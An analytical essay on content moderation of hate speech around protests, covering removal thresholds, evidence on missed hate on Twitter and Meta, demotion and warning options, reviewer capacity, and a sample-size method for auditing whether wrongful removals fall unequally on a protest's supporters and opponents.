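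Hate speech does not always surge after an attack. According to *Solidarity and strife after the Atlanta spa shootings*, the share of tweets about Asians that expressed solidarity rose from 22.7% to 27.2% after the attacks in March 2021, while the rate of anti-Asian tweets barely changed. A platform that had lowered its threshold that week, expecting more hate, would mostly have put sympathetic posts at risk of wrongful removal.

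The threshold for removal should fall only if each missed hateful post does more harm than usual. An increase in hate makes a given post more likely to be hateful, but it doesn't change the harm done by either kind of error. When the base rate rises from 1% to 3%, a post with a 60% chance of being hateful becomes one with an 82% chance, and a calibrated system with a threshold of 0.75 now removes it. Each missed post could well do more harm during a march, when a racist attack on a named organiser may reach people who know where she will be. If that harm triples as well, the ratio of harm from a wrongful removal to harm from a missed post returns to its original value.

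Missed hate also discourages speech. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* argues that abusers use threats and slurs to intimidate and discredit people, which makes public debate less free. GLAAD reports that in a survey by three campaign groups, 77% of respondents said they felt less safe expressing themselves after Meta's policy changes of January 2025. One wrote that they were afraid to comment because of the violence in other people's comments. According to UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025), the 7,000 respondents were mainly women and LGBTQ people, so the 77% does not describe users in general. The figure also measures how safe people felt, so it cannot show how many posts they decided not to write.

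The two sides of this argument are mostly concerned with different posts. Much of the speech that a higher threshold would protect is ambiguous, such as swearing, quotation and slogans. The hate that does most to drive people out is often explicit and violent. In their audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed most about the extreme cases, so errors there should be rarer. A platform could therefore raise the threshold for insults during a protest and leave it unchanged for violent hate.

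### How much hate platforms miss

That audit also gives the best measurement of missed hate. Tonneau and colleagues checked their 540,000 labelled tweets five months after they were posted and found about 80% of the hateful ones still online. Account suspensions explained the loss of only 8.6%, and users may have deleted some of the other missing tweets themselves.

Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. In the same analysis, the difference between hateful and neutral tweets was too small to distinguish from zero. Violent hate showed no difference from other hate, although there was too little of it to detect anything but a large gap. Twitter therefore seems hardly to have been selecting hateful tweets at all, rather than using a cautious threshold and accepting that it would miss some.

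The audit covers the text of tweets from one day in September 2022, and Elon Musk bought Twitter during the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the earlier management, because the old moderation team stayed for about a month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. They also cite an earlier estimate that only 3.6% of hateful English tweets from 2020 were gone after a month.

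### Counts of abuse after Meta's changes

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Safety Off*, a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, CCDH selected 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats from the House of Representatives, compared comments from the six months before Meta's moderation change with those from the six months after, and used two OpenAI language models to classify them.

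The table lists hate speech and threats separately. Its last two columns show CCDH's counts divided by the total number of comments, which rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

| Kind of comment | Before | After | Per 1,000 comments, before | Per 1,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

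Hate speech and threats each more than quadrupled in number, but per comment they rose only about 1.7-fold, and harassment did not rise. Much of the increase came from a rise in total comments, which Ynetnews links to Meta's decision to recommend political posts again. The totals matter to the politicians, who receive all of these comments, but the rates are a better guide to whether moderation got worse.

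Even the 1.7-fold rise could have other causes. A new president took office that month, and the study has no comparison group, such as the same politicians' comments on another platform. If the researchers collected comments from both periods at once, the older ones had more time to be deleted, which would exaggerate the rise. CCDH puts the models' accuracy at about 79%. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* warns that classification errors can distort this sort of before-and-after comparison unless researchers check the classifier on the platform's own language.

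A smaller count, in ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook Directed at Jewish Members* (2025), measures hate speech more directly. It covers comments to Jewish members of Congress. The Jerusalem Post reports averages of 6.5 antisemitic comments a day before 4 February 2025 and nearly 30 a day from then until 7 April. The jump came four weeks after Meta's announcement, which is compatible with a gradual change in enforcement but also with another event in early February.

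Meta disputes this account. Christopher quotes a spokesperson as saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct, roughly the share of what users see that breaks the rule, did not increase throughout 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as consistent in most areas in the first half of 2026. But Meta measures prevalence against its own rule, which it had loosened, so newly permitted insults do not count. Hateful conduct could also rise sharply on a hundred politicians' pages, or in posts about a protest, while the average across Facebook stayed steady.

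The 2026 report also gives an "enforcement precision" of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven or twelve actions across all of Meta's rules was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more favorable figure, with less than 0.1% of all content wrongly removed in a quarter. Since users produced hundreds of billions of items, 0.1% would still be hundreds of millions.

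Christopher reports a fivefold rise on X in violent threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates before the November 2026 midterms, which is evidence of threats during an election campaign, not of missed hate. Christopher also cites an April study that does offer evidence of missed hate, in which Instagram left up 93% of the hateful and extremist content flagged from white supremacist and neo-Nazi accounts. However, those accounts were chosen because they were extreme.

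### Warnings, reduced reach and delay

A milder response is worth using only if it spares harmless posts more than it spares hateful ones. Say that demoting a post prevents a share e of the harm that a hateful post would do, and inflicts a share k of the harm of a wrongful removal. Demotion then beats doing nothing when

p > k × C_FP / (k × C_FP + e × C_FN)

Assume that a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, that wrongly demoting a post does 20% of the harm of wrongly removing it (k = 0.2), and that demoting a hateful post prevents 60% of the harm of leaving it alone (e = 0.6). The platform should then demote posts with at least a 0.5 probability of being hateful and remove them only above 0.86. If it could only remove posts or leave them alone, it would remove everything above 0.75.

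But a demotion that cuts a post's audience by 60% does so whether or not the post is hateful. If audience were all that mattered, k would equal e, both thresholds would be 0.75, and demotion would gain nothing. The case for demotion depends on avoiding the other harms of removal, such as the strike on the account and the loss of the post as a record. A platform that demotes posts secretly or counts demotions as strikes loses part of that advantage.

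Tonneau and colleagues looked for signs that Twitter was demoting the worst hate. They expected demoted tweets to attract less engagement, but found that violent hate attracted no less engagement than comparable tweets. The test is indirect because they had no view counts, and it doesn't show whether demotion works when it is used.

Warnings come in two forms. A label on a published post leaves it available but can wrongly mark a harmless author as hateful. A prompt before posting asks the author to reconsider, and lets someone who is quoting hate add the missing context or post anyway. Twitter tested prompts in a randomised experiment, and users who saw them went on to post about 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who did not. That is a small effect on offensive language in general, and a committed racist can ignore the prompt. But a prompt delays a protester by only a few seconds, so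 platforms can show it even when a post's hate-speech score is low.

PEN America proposes filtering suspected abuse the way email filters keep suspected spam out of the inbox. This protects the person a post is aimed at without deleting the post for everyone. It works better for hateful replies to an organiser than for a hateful video with a million viewers.

Human review is the only response that can separate the hateful posts from the harmless ones, but it takes time. Lammerts and colleagues count each referral to a moderator as a loss because the post stays visible until it is reviewed. Hiding the post during that time shifts the loss to its author. During a march, reviewers should probably start with posts that will no longer be useful the next day.

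Review capacity is the main limit. In Tonneau and colleagues' earlier HateDay study, reviewing the top-scoring 1% of all tweets would have caught only 20% to 40% of hate in most languages and countries. In the 2026 study's simulation of a ranked review queue, the moderators X reported having in 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. Moderation worked reasonably well in English, French and German, but tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were in effect unmoderated.

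With reviewers paid $20 an hour, preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation assumes that reviewers see posts soon after they go up, but it suggests that a platform could afford extra reviewers for the week of a large protest, at least in English. *To Jev or Not? (2026)* raises a cheaper possibility, sending uncertain posts from a fast model to a stronger one, but leaves testing it to future research.

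### A two-sided audit

Whether errors fall on one camp is something an auditor can measure. The method follows from the definition of the false-positive rate:

1. Draw a random sample of posts about the protest, including any the platform has removed. Starting from flagged posts would measure precision instead.
2. Have people sort the posts into supporters' and opponents', without seeing what the classifier did.
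3. Have annotators from both camps mark hate speech under a written definition that requires a protected characteristic. Set the hateful posts aside.
4. Look up which of the remaining posts the system flagged, and compare the two rates.

The number of posts needed on each side, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

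where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates.

| Difference to detect | Posts needed per side |
|---|---|
| False-positive rates of 2% and 4% | 1,140 harmless posts |
| False-positive rates of 2% and 3% | 3,820 harmless posts |
| False-positive rates of 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 harmless posts |
| Miss rates of 20% and 30% | 290 hateful posts |

The first row would take a small team a few weeks. It compares counts of only about 23 and 46 wrongly flagged posts, so a few dubious labels could change the result. Two annotators should therefore reread every flagged post. The third row matters for automatic deletion, where thresholds are high and false alarms are rarer.

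The last row is needed because a system can have equal false-positive rates across camps and still miss more of one camp's hate. It takes the most work to measure of the four. If 1% of a camp's posts are hateful, finding 290 of them by random sampling means reading about 29,000 posts. The auditors can't shorten the search by using the classifier's own scores, since that would leave out the hate it misses.

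A gap in wrongful removals between a protest's supporters and opponents would be unequal treatment whatever its cause. It would not show that the system reacts to politics, because one side may swear more. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry (2025)*, an audit of the hate filter on the streaming site Twitch, reports that nearly 73% of the false positives from one dataset contained profanity. Comparing the two sides separately among posts with and without swearing would help to find the cause.

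Outsiders can do part of such an audit today by running a set of protest posts through a commercial moderation tool or an open model. To audit a platform's actual decisions, they also need the removed posts, the posts' scores, the thresholds in force when each decision was made, and records of demotions. Only the platform has all of these. Tonneau and colleagues could tell from their own copies which tweets had disappeared, but not why, or whether Twitter had demoted a tweet. They note that researchers' access has shrunk since then.

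In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, which could include the wrongful flagging of political speech. The European Commission has only recently begun enforcing the Act's transparency duties, issuing its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. Meta could study the problem without waiting for a request. It already has samples of posts labelled to estimate how common hate speech is, so it could also have the protest posts in those samples labelled by stance and publish the false-positive rate for each side.
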